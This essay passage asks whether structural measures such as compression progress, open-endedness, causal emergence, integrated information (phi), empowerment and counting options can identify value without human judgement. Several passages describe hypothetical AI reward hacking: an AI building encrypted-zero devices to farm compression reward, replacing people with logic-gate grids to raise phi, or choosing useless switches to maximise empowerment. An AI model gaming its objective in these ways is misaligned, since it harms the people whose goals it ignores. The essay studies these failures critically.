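A practical drawback is that the agent finds out what an object was worth only after doing the work of learning from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They prove that, under two standard ways of assigning probabilities to strings, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each further bit of model complexity that the agent explores without one. After ten such bits, the chance has fallen by a factor of about a thousand. A third way, which penalises long running times,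 gives almost no chance of further progress at all. Because the proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. In these experiments too, the longer a string had gone without progress, the less progress remained.

This would help an agent decide what to study next, but it doesn't show whether the subject is worth studying for any other reason. For example, a torturer may learn as much about pain as a doctor does.

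### Yudkowsky's encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber has sometimes claimed that the theory does more than explain curiosity. His *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) suggests that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, he proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI. This is a critic's account, as Arbital was a site for writing on AI alignment by Yudkowsky and others. The talk's title, as given in The New Atlantis's live coverage (2009), mentions the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour, but not morality.

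The 2008 paper makes a more modest claim. It describes curiosity as a way to help the agent solve problems that come from outside it, and adds the curiosity reward to an ordinary reward for solving them. It also explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

In the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky suggested a much easier way for an AI to collect compression progress. It could build a device that encrypts a long row of zeros with a random key, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key. A million encrypted zeros look like a million coin tosses and take a million bits to store. Once the AI has the key, it can instead store the key, the decryption method and an instruction to write a million zeros, which might take 10,000 bits. The reward is 990,000 bits, as much as for 330 discoveries like the one about the tides, and the device can have another puzzle ready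 a moment later. An AI that maximised this reward would have reason to build as many of these devices as it could rather than spend time on art.

Arbital calls this kind of mistake an unforeseen maximum. A designer sees that art and science score best among the behaviours that come to mind, and concludes that a maximiser would choose them. But the maximiser chooses from everything it can do. Forbidding the device probably wouldn't help much, because the next-best option is likely to be similar.

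A defender could reply that a good compressor would stop the trick from working. The old and new compressors have to describe the same history, which includes the key once the AI has solved a puzzle. After a few puzzles, the old compressor might already contain a method for using such keys. It would then do as well as the new one, and the reward would fall to zero. But this depends on the compressor's design. If it predicts each bit only from earlier bits, it can't use a key that arrives at the end, except by memorising it, so the AI would earn the reward every time. Even with a better compressor, the AI could keep inventing kinds of puzzle for which the compressor had no method yet.

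Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009, and Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, examines when it holds. Rayhawk's puzzle uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. If a 1,000-bit seed produces 2,000 bits of output, the agent must store 2,000 bits at first but only about 1,000 once it learns the seed, so its reward is about 1,000 bits.

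Looks observes that the agent gets no reward from the puzzle if it counts only the length of its description and ignores computing time. The agent could then store the first 1,000 bits of the output with an instruction to try every seed until one fits, and learning the seed would not make the description shorter. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds to try, and Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power. Looks accepts the objection for these agents.

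Looks also considers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, and estimates that learning an n-bit seed would then save only about log n bits. This estimate seems too low. For a 1,000-bit seed, the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts add 1,000 bits to the 1,000 bits of output that the agent must store to recognise the right seed. The agent would therefore start at about 2,000 bits and still save about 1,000 by learning the seed.

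Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with no weight for pseudorandom strings and some weight for books, faces and the like. This would remove the reward for both kinds of puzzle, but somebody would have to decide which data are important, and that is a value judgment.

Yudkowsky's objection is about what happens when a powerful AI maximises compression progress, so it counts against the safety claim. It is a weaker objection to using compression progress to choose a robot's next exercise or to partly explain why people enjoy music.

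### Novel and learnable for whom?

Most people would not consider an AI creative if it kept solving encrypted zeros. Researchers who work on *open-endedness* want systems that keep producing new kinds of things, as evolution and human technology have done. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness using a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it satisfies two conditions.

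- *Novelty*: if the observer stops learning at any time t, then after every future artifact T there comes another, T′, that is harder to predict. In symbols, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E stands for the average over chance.
- *Learnability*: seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose a student has looked at ten aircraft from a program that designs them. Her expected error in predicting the twentieth design is 5, and for the thirtieth it is 8, so the later design is more novel to her. After she has looked at fifteen, her expected error on the twentieth falls to 4, so she is learning. If both patterns continue, the program is open-ended for her.

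The definition excludes the noisy television. With ordinary static, the observer soon learns that every pixel is equally likely to be black or white. After that, no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static doesn't meet the novelty requirement. If somebody keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new pattern of noise, each pattern may be novel, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

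Hughes and colleagues stress that whether something counts as open-ended under this definition depends heavily on the observer. A mouse might find the aircraft novel but could not learn from them, while an alien who knew an immense amount about aerospace engineering could understand them all and find nothing new. The observer's memory also matters. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will find them open-ended until she begins to forget the earlier ones. For example, once she has forgotten what a derivative is, reading more will no longer help her with the chain rule.

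The observer also chooses the error measure ℓ, and with it which features of an artifact to learn about. In this framework, those features are the interesting ones. If one observer tries to predict the fuel consumption of each new aircraft and another tries to predict the colour of its seats, they may disagree about whether the same program is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues require the error measure to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, which stops an observer from cheating but doesn't make fuel consumption more important than seat colour.

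Hughes and colleagues give humans priority as observers, partly because they want artifacts that are valuable to people and partly for safety. A superintelligence with a better memory might keep finding its own work open-ended after people could no longer follow it.

Artifacts that are novel and learnable to human observers aren't necessarily good. A stream of new computer viruses, for example, can be both to a security analyst for years. Hughes and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and say separately that people need to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that benefits humanity.

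People who study creativity usually add usefulness to novelty for a similar reason. Patel (2026), in *Measuring Constructive Creativity in AI-Augmented Work*, tried to measure both with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. "Divergence" is how far apart a set of words is in meaning, and "alignment" is how well a proposed word fits some target words. Patel tested these measures on 144 puzzles in which the solver has to find one word that connects three others. Alignment distinguished the correct answers from chance. Patel also expected the divergence of the three given words to predict how hard people found a puzzle, but it did not. Alignment could serve as a proxy for usefulness here only because each puzzle supplied the target words.

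### Borrowing a human sense of interest

Open-ended systems rarely come with targets like these. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang and colleagues wanted an agent that would keep choosing new tasks for itself in a large simulated world. The agent could choose the tasks on which it was improving fastest, but a world can contain endless tasks that are learnable and dull. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can make progress on collecting three, then four. The researchers argued that nobody knew how to define "interesting" or "worthwhile" precisely, but that large language models had learned a sense of both from human writing, so they asked one which tasks were interesting.

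Their experiments compared agents that chose their next task at random, by learning progress alone, or by learning progress together with the language model's judgement. Agents that used the language model did better than the others. In one of the test worlds, a simplified Minecraft-style game, the researchers had added many repetitive tasks. The result is good evidence that a language model can recognise tasks that people would find repetitive, but weaker evidence that it can tell which of the other tasks are worth doing.

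Faldor and colleagues extended the method in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), where a language model also invents the tasks and writes the code for their simulated worlds. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a language model then judges whether the new task is interesting. The criteria it is given include whether the task is novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile. An AI might estimate the first three from structure, but "worthwhile" is a value criterion, and the model's idea of it comes from people.

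Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt how far it will generalise. A machine may learn nothing from something that teaches a human, because the two already know different things and learn in different ways. They add that current language models have no special insight into what they are about to learn, and that human intuition may be a poor guide in fields humans have not explored. These are serious problems for anyone who wants a machine to keep learning without supervision, but relying on human intuition is the reason to use the method if the machine is meant to produce things that people care about.

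More recent systems differ in how much they rely on people's judgement. MAGELLAN, which Gaven and colleagues presented in 2025, is the closest to a purely structural approach. A language-model agent learns to predict its own learning progress on a large set of goals, and practises those on which it expects to improve. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, writes and rewrites programs, and keeps those that do well on a test the user supplies. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that modifies its own code and scores the modified versions on standard programming benchmarks. For future systems, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recommend tracking how recently the system made substantial progress on each task. Neither their proposal nor MAGELLAN uses a judge to decide whether a task is worthwhile, but MAGELLAN's designers still supplied the goals it chooses from.

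## Can causal power pick out what is valuable?

Whether something is novel or learnable depends on what the observer already knows. Causal power seems to avoid this problem, because what a thing does to its surroundings doesn't depend on who is watching. Ryo's open-ended alternative used causal power to rank a beaver above a rockfall, but included no formula for measuring it. Researchers who study consciousness and complex systems have proposed several formulas.

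### Setting a state and watching what follows

To measure a system's causal power, a researcher sets the system to each of its states in turn, lets it run for one step and records the state it ends up in. She has to set the states herself, because two events she only observes can occur together without one causing the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause a storm.

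*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a measure called *effective information*. If a researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often, its effective information is the mutual information between the state she sets and the state that follows. A switch that turns a lamp on and off has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

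A less tidy case is a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to 1, 2 or 3. From state 4, it always stays there. The researcher sets the system to each state a quarter of the time.

1. After one step, the system is equally likely to be in any of the four states. Someone who doesn't know where it started is therefore uncertain by log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. If she learns that it started in 1, 2 or 3, three possibilities remain, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If it started in 4, none remains. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
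3. Knowing the start therefore removes 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and this is the effective information.

We can group states 1 to 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each state then always leads to itself. If the researcher puts the system in each state half the time, the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the more detailed four-state description.

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi called this gain *causal emergence*. The gain can be large. If a system moves at random among 999 states but never leaves a thousandth once it is there, the detailed description has about 0.01 bits and the grouped one has 1. Hoel compares grouping to error correction on a telephone line, because it removes the noise about which of the 999 states comes next.

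Hoel concludes from such cases that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017). An agent description explains what someone does by their desires and intentions, and people usually suppose that it is only a convenient summary of what atoms cause. If Hoel is right, an AI that had only a description of atoms might be able to find the people among them by searching for the groupings with the most causal power.

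### Who chooses the groups and the weights?

If we instead group the same four states by pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the effective information falls to about 0.08 bits. Hoel proposes trying every grouping and using the one with the highest score, so that nobody has to choose. This is reasonable for small systems, but even eight states have 4,140 possible groupings, and the search also needs a list of detailed states to start from.

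The search can also merge states that do different things. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique by Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, borrows an example about cholesterol. One kind of cholesterol may protect the heart while another harms it, so the effect of setting someone's total cholesterol depends on the mixture. Hoel's theory fixes the mixture by setting each detailed state equally often and averaging the results. If one detailed state kills an animal and another leaves it alive, the animal dies half the time in the grouped state. That average leaves out which detailed state kills the animal, which is the most important fact for anyone judging outcomes.

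The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects to the weights and calls the whole effect a "normalization issue". In the four-state system, the researcher set state 4 a quarter of the time before the grouping and half the time after it. If she keeps the original weights, she sets A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, and the grouped description also has 0.81 bits, so there is no gain. Aaronson points out that the gain has to disappear whenever the weights match, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the grouped one.

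Hoel has a good reason for weighting the groups equally. To find out what a light switch does, people compare up with down, as in a randomised trial, without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. That is a sensible way to study a switch, but Aaronson objects to comparing two levels of description under different weights.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel revised the theory partly to meet this criticism. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1, and it runs from 0 to 1. *Determinism* is how reliably a state fixes what comes next, and *specificity* is how far different states lead to different results. With n states, determinism is 1 minus the average uncertainty about the next state once the current state is known, divided by log₂ n. Specificity is the total uncertainty about the next state divided by log₂ n.

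The four-state system has a determinism of 1 − 1.19/2 ≈ 0.41 and a specificity of 1, so its score is 0.41. The grouped version scores 1 with equal weights and 0.81 with the inherited ones. Grouping raises the score either way, which supports Hoel's claim that causal emergence no longer depends on choosing interventions uniformly. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) had already found such gains with many measures and several sets of weights. The one exception was overall effective information with naturally occurring weights, which is the case Aaronson described.

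But with inherited weights, both descriptions still contain 0.81 bits. The score rises only because the new formula divides by 2 when there are four states and by 1 when there are two. Hoel also offers a version based on plain probabilities, which rises from 0.33 to 1 with either set of weights, because it's easier to predict that the system will be somewhere in A than to predict which of three states it will be in. So the revision shows that the grouped description is more reliable, which Aaronson never denied, but not that grouping adds information.

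The revised theory also merges states step by step and measures how much each step adds to the score, whereas the earlier version picked a single best grouping. In one of Hoel's eight-state examples, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 as four interchangeable states merge, and further merging adds nothing. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible sequence of groupings. This better answers the worry about arbitrary groupings, but it still assumes that the detailed states and all their probabilities are known from the start.

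Neither version would be a good thing to maximise. A computer disk that keeps whatever is on it stays in the same state, so its effective information equals its capacity. A one-terabyte disk has 8 trillion bits even if it is full of gibberish. The revised score ignores size, so a light switch gets the maximum of 1. Jansma and Hoel also show how to build systems from simple cycles so that exactly one chosen grouping contributes. None of this counts against Hoel's theory as an account of emergence, and he doesn't propose it as a goal for AI. He does suggest that it could help with AI safety by revealing the structure of neural networks.

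### Integrated information

The disk scores well although its parts do not affect one another. *Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness, has a central measure, *phi* (Φ), that excludes such cases. Phi is roughly the amount of causal influence a system would lose if someone cut it in two at its weakest point.

Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* describes an early way to calculate phi. The calculation divides the system into parts A and B, sets A at random while holding B fixed, and measures in bits how much B's next state varies. It then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. It repeats this for every way of dividing the system. Phi is the total for the division that scores lowest, after an adjustment that stops very lopsided divisions from automatically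 scoring lowest.

Two memory cells that each keep their own bit have a phi of zero, because changing one never affects the other. If each cell instead copies the other's bit at every step, one bit of influence passes each way, and phi is 2.

Tononi ties phi to existence by postulating that a system exists *intrinsically*, for itself and not just for an observer, if it can make a difference to itself. To tie phi to experience, he starts from what he takes to be obvious about any experience, such as that it is unified and is one specific way. He then asks what a physical system would need to support experience, and answers that its causal power over itself must not break up into independent parts. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its phi is above zero, and more conscious the higher its phi.

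This could matter a great deal for judging value from structure, because phi might give an AI a way to find conscious beings. Ryo's instruction to take more care around such beings was a value criterion, but an AI would still need a way to find them.

### Aaronson's counterexample

Aaronson replied with a system that has a huge phi and does almost nothing. It takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at several points. For example, the numbers 3 and 2 give 3 + 2x, which is 5 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2. Changing either number changes both answers. With longer lists, every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs, so the system can't be divided into parts that depend only weakly on each other. Engineers use such calculations in error-correcting codes, including those on CDs and DVDs.

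In Aaronson's final version, phi is half the information in the system. He argues that with a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, phi would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. In the original system, every division tied for weakest and the formula didn't settle which one to use, so he had to repeat some of the outputs to get a definite answer. One could object that a real machine would do the calculation with small components that each connect to only a few others, which might lower phi. Aaronson answers that some error-correcting codes achieve similar integration with few connections per component.

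Tononi responded in an essay that Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. He accepted the consequence and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, simple components that output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, would be conscious. By Aaronson's estimate, the phi of such a grid is about the square root of the number of gates, so anyone could exceed a given brain's phi by building a large enough grid. A single line of gates would have a tiny phi however long it was. Pautz (2015) notes in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that this implies a grid with ten times your phi would have ten times your amount of consciousness. An AI that measured value by the amount of consciousness would have a reason to replace people with grids.

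Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as it did the belief that the sun went round the earth. A theory of consciousness should therefore be judged by facts. One such fact is that removing the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, hardly affects consciousness, even though it has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex has only 16 billion. The cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another, so its phi should be low, as the theory requires.

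Aaronson replied with an analogy to temperature. If a new instrument indicated that boiling water was colder than ice, nobody would accept this as a surprising discovery, because being hotter than ice is part of what people mean when they call boiling water hot. Physicists' definition of temperature got such cases right, so people could trust it in cases where they had no opinion. Aaronson also noticed that Tononi was relying on common sense himself. Removing the cerebellum shows that *the patient's* consciousness doesn't depend on it, but the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness. Aaronson supposed that Tononi might find this idea obviously implausible, but Tononi had already ruled out obvious implausibility as a reason to reject a conscious grid.

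I think Aaronson wins this part of the argument, although he hasn't shown that grids are unconscious.

*The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (Aaronson, 2019) emphasises that there is no independent instrument for detecting consciousness. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from cases where our intuitions about what is conscious are clear. If a theory matches those intuitions in many cases, we may be justified in trusting it over them in a few others. But agreement with intuition can support a measure only if disagreement would count against it.

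The same applies to a structural measure of value. Suppose an AI calculates that a valley full of gates is better than a town. Its designers may have wanted the measure because they distrusted their own judgement, but they can only use that judgement to decide whether the AI has made a moral discovery or has a bad formula. If they test the measure against clear cases, they are using values to choose it, but without such a test they have no reason to believe it.

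### An epidemic and a vaccine

Even if Tononi is right about grids, phi measures how much experience there is, not whether it is pleasant. His theory uses a more detailed structure to describe what an experience is like, but someone would still have to decide which structures are good.

Causal power in general has the same gap. Suppose that releasing a virus in a town causes an epidemic nine times in ten, and that the town stays healthy nine times in ten when nobody releases it. The release then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the town's health. Now suppose that nine in ten unvaccinated towns would have an epidemic, and that a vaccine prevents it nine times in ten. The vaccine also carries about 0.53 bits. *An informational approach to uncover the age group interactions in epidemic spreading* (2023) applies effective information to the spread of disease, and the calculation would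 be the same if people were passing on a useful skill.

Counting the variety of effects, as Ryo does, doesn't help much. An epidemic closes a town's schools, empties its streets, ruins some businesses and creates others, while a vaccine that works well may leave the town much as it was.

A defender's best answer is to count only changes that preserve the causal power of others. This rules out the virus, because people who are dead or very ill can do little, but still counts the vaccine. Jansma and Hoel make a similar point about merging humans with AI, for example through brain implants. They argue that human freedom requires a person's psychology to contribute to what her brain and body do, and that any merger must preserve that contribution. The proposal is appealing because killing, enslaving and disabling people all reduce what they can bring about. But it is harder to apply when one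 party's power limits another's.

A lynx that eats a hare ends everything the hare could have done, so a rule that protects each individual would forbid lynxes to hunt. The defender could instead protect total causal power. If 100 hares would strip a valley bare and leave only 10 alive by spring, while hunting by lynxes would leave 40, the rule would allow the hunting. But the same reasoning could justify killing people in an overcrowded town. The defender also has to say who the "others" are, because a vaccine that eradicates a virus permanently ends the virus's causal power. The defender could use Phi to decide what counts, but a large grid of logic gates would then rank above the hares.

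Causal power alone doesn't show whether a punishment is deserved. Suppose that prison reduces a robber's power over what happens in his town from 5 bits to 1, while five people he would have robbed each keep 1 bit that they would have lost. If we can add these up, the total rises by 1 bit and the sentence counts as an improvement. But convicting an innocent man to calm a riot could produce the same figures. A defender of the measure can reply that in a fair court the verdict depends on what the defendant did, and that an AI could measure this causal relation. That would distinguish an honest judge from one who takes bribes, but not a court that reliably jails robbers from one that reliably jails people for praying, because in both courts the verdict depends on what the defendant did.

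The defender has a better answer for monopolies. If one company owns the only railway in a valley, the villagers can reach more places than they could with no railway, so the company seems to have increased their power. Compared with people served by two competing railways, though, they depend on one company's decisions. The defender could avoid choosing between these comparisons by counting only the power that people keep whatever the company decides. The measure would then detect the villagers' dependence even if the company never closed a station, and the AI wouldn't need to know what the trains were for. This is a success for a structural measure. However, the valley's only surgeon would register in the same way, because her patients depend on her decisions too, and most people would not want the AI to treat her as a threat.

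Using phi to decide whose power counts could even lead the AI to preserve a group's power instead of its members'. According to Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, the theory implies that if the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group's phi exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. A railway company whose employees communicated that intensely would then replace them among the "others" whose power the AI must preserve.

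## Does counting a person's options need a view of which options matter?

The villagers with one railway depended on the company, but they could reach more places than villagers with none. This suggests a simpler measure than causal power. An AI could count the options each person has, such as the places a villager can reach, without asking which of them anyone wants.

### Empowerment on a grid

Empowerment is the best-known measure of this kind. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to capture "how much control or influence" an agent has, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes them. Let A be the sequence of actions an agent takes over the next n steps, and S what its sensors register afterwards. Its empowerment is

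E = max I(A; S),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The maximum is there because empowerment is about what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. Someone who stays at home by choice has more empowerment than someone who is locked in.

If every action has a definite result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot stands on a large grid and at each step can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. Its sensors tell it which square it is on.

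- One step ahead in the open, it can reach 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.
- One step ahead in a corner, walls block two of the moves. It can reach 3 squares, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.
- Two steps ahead in the open, it has 25 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same square. It can reach 13 squares (its own, 4 that are one move away and 8 that are two moves away), which gives log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

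Counting reachable squares no longer measures empowerment when the results of actions are uncertain. If the floor is so slippery that every action is equally likely to send the robot to any of the five squares, the robot can still reach all five, but its empowerment is zero because its choice of action doesn't affect where it ends up.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. In a 10 × 10 maze, a robot's empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares to 5.52 bits in the most central ones, or from about 11 reachable squares to about 46. A robot that moves towards higher empowerment will therefore leave dead ends without anyone telling it that they are bad.

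These numbers depend on two choices. The first is how far ahead to look. Over 100 steps, the robot could reach all 100 squares of the maze from anywhere, so every square would score log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits and the robot would have no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent finds every position equally good.

The second choice is what the robot can sense. In one experiment, the grid contained a box that the robot could push. When the robot could sense only its own position, the box made no difference to its empowerment. When it could also sense the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, even though its actions had the same physical effects as before. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes this choice into the formula as a "sensor", which picks out the parts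 of the future that the agent seeks to control.

### Ten switches and a hospital door

Suppose a woman is in a room with ten switches that aren't connected to anything, and at each step she can flip one switch or do nothing. In ten steps she can produce any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on-off patterns, so the switches give her 10 bits of empowerment. If the room also had a door to a hospital, which she could go through or not, the door would add at most 1 bit.

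Counting options over a longer period helps somewhat. If she would die without treatment, a count that covered several years would attribute to the hospital everything she could do after she recovered. But it would also include the patterns she could make on the switches, and a hospital that relieved her pain without prolonging her life might still add very little to the total.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in a preprint, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, that the problem can be arbitrarily severe. In one of their worked examples, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot chooses which of two control panels will respond to her.

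The first panel has seven switches that don't affect any of her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes 8 possibilities a step and 8³ = 512 possible histories over three steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories instead of final states, so this panel gives log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The second panel lets her reach any one of her four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories and about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the first panel and leave her unable to achieve any of her goals. It would make the same choice if it counted final states, because the switches can end in 64 patterns (6 bits) and the second panel has only 5 outcomes (2.32 bits). Adding switches and steps can widen the gap without limit.

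Empowerment does better in the same preprint when every outcome is something the person might want. In 1,000 randomly generated environments of this kind, the ranking of situations by empowerment had a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking by how attainable her goals were, so the two agreed about which of two situations was better roughly 79% of the time. Empowerment is therefore a fair guide when there is nothing useless to control, but somebody first has to decide what is useless. Measuring attainability also requires a view about which options matter, because it needs a list of the goals people might have.

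### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists and philosophers had been arguing about a similar problem for decades. Economists usually judge a set of options by the best one in it, so a graduate who wants to be an engineer is as well off with engineering as her only option as she is with a hundred careers to choose from. Many people think she is better off with the hundred careers because she has more freedom, which raises the question of how to measure how much more she has.

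Pattanaik and Xu (1990, published online in 2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options:

1. *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train is exactly as free as someone who can only drive.
2. *Strict monotonicity*: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
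3. *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they are equal.

Each of these sounds reasonable, but together they imply that a set with more options always offers more freedom, and that sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

Comparing {train, bus} with {car, bicycle} shows why. The train alone ranks equally with the car alone by the first axiom, so independence lets us add the bus to both, and {train, bus} ranks equally with {car, bus}. The bus alone also ranks equally with the bicycle alone, so we can add the car to both, and {car, bus} ranks equally with {car, bicycle}. Therefore {train, bus} ranks equally with {car, bicycle}. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. For sets of different sizes, {train, bus} ranks above {train} by strict monotonicity. Adding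 the car to both shows that {train, bus, car} ranks above {train, car}, so three options rank above two, and so on.

The proof never mentions what the options are like, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up at least one axiom.

### Terrible options and two cars

The economist Amartya Sen, whose earlier lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987) distinguished freedom's intrinsic value from its instrumental role, rejected the first axiom. He thought it absurd that someone choosing among three options she considers terrible should have as much freedom as someone choosing among three she considers good. The same problem arises when each person has only one option. A person who can only hop home on one leg seems less free than one who can only walk home normally, because she would choose to walk.

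Others reject strict monotonicity. A traveller who can take the train seems no freer when somebody also offers to shoot her. Clemens Puppe suggested in 1996 that each set need only contain at least one option whose loss would reduce freedom, so other options could add nothing. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson gives five conditions that he thinks should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. One covers a similar case, where the added option is one that any rational person must like less than those already available.

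Near-duplicate options are a problem for the independence axiom. By the first axiom, a train alone offers as much freedom as a red car alone. If we add a blue car to both, independence implies that {train, blue car} offers no more freedom than {red car, blue car}. But the second traveller can only drive, and the colour of the car makes little difference to her. One possible fix is to sort the options into as few groups of similar options as possible and count the groups. The two cars then count as one option, while a train and a car count as two.

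This deals with the cars, provided somebody has said which options are similar. The two cars are very different for a traveller whose religion forbids her to use anything red, and the train and the car may be duplicates for someone who only wants to arrive by noon. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) avoids a separate judgement of similarity by treating two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The woman's 1,024 switch patterns would then count as one option, as they should. But this works only because the description already includes the preferences she might have.

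### Carter's defence of counting

Ian Carter, a political philosopher, thinks the critics confuse how free people are with how good their options are. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning value that doesn't reduce to the value of the particular things people are free to do. Similarly, a person can be glad to have £1,000 without knowing what she will buy, and we can count her money without approving of her purchases.

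Carter can therefore say that someone with three terrible options is just as free as someone with three good ones, but worse off in other ways. This is a good reply to Sen because it explains why a comfortable prisoner might still complain about her lack of freedom, and why people who disagree about religion can agree that a government has taken away some of their liberty. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* defends the related view that a ranking of options needs a purely numerical component to be neutral between people's values.

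Carter handles near-duplicates by measuring actions physically, by the range of movements and results open to a person, taking into account which actions she can combine. A second car of a different colour hardly extends this range. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* presents the worry that a physical measure can't capture diversity, because diversity depends on which differences are significant, and significance is a matter of value. Voting is a hard case for such a measure, because moving a pencil two centimetres to vote for a different candidate is a tiny physical change, while walking across an empty field is a large one.

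In 1979, the philosopher Charles Taylor compared restrictions in Communist Albania and London. Albania banned religious practice but had few traffic lights, while London's traffic lights stopped people from doing what they wanted many times a day. If we counted only those restrictions, Albania might rank as freer. Carter's side can reply that the Albanian government also restricted travel, speech and work, so a complete count might favour Britain. That may well be right, but nobody has made such a count, and most people are confident about the answer without one.

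If Carter's defence is right, an AI can't judge which of two situations is better by measuring freedom alone, because two people can be equally free when one of them has only terrible options. The AI would have to weigh freedom against the value of the options, so it would need to know that value.

Comparing two sets of options doesn't require a view of which options matter when one set contains everything in the other and something more. A person who chooses well can then do at least as well with the larger set, whatever she wants. Basteck and Lojkine prove a similar result for group decision rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, such as some ways of assigning pupils to schools. Under a mild assumption about what people might prefer, replacing one of these rules with another makes some people better off and nobody worse off, whatever everyone's preferences, exactly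 when it expands some people's sets of options and shrinks nobody's.

But few choices are like this. The switches and the hospital door are different options, so neither set contains the other. Even a dictatorship passes the test in one sense. Basteck and Lojkine note that no other rule gives everyone more freedom, because the dictator can already choose anything.

### Options for an unknown goal

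When neither of two sets of options contains the other, we can compare them by asking how useful each would be to someone whose goals we don't yet know. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who may turn out to prefer either teaching or civil engineering. While she is unsure, having both careers open is worth more to her than having one.

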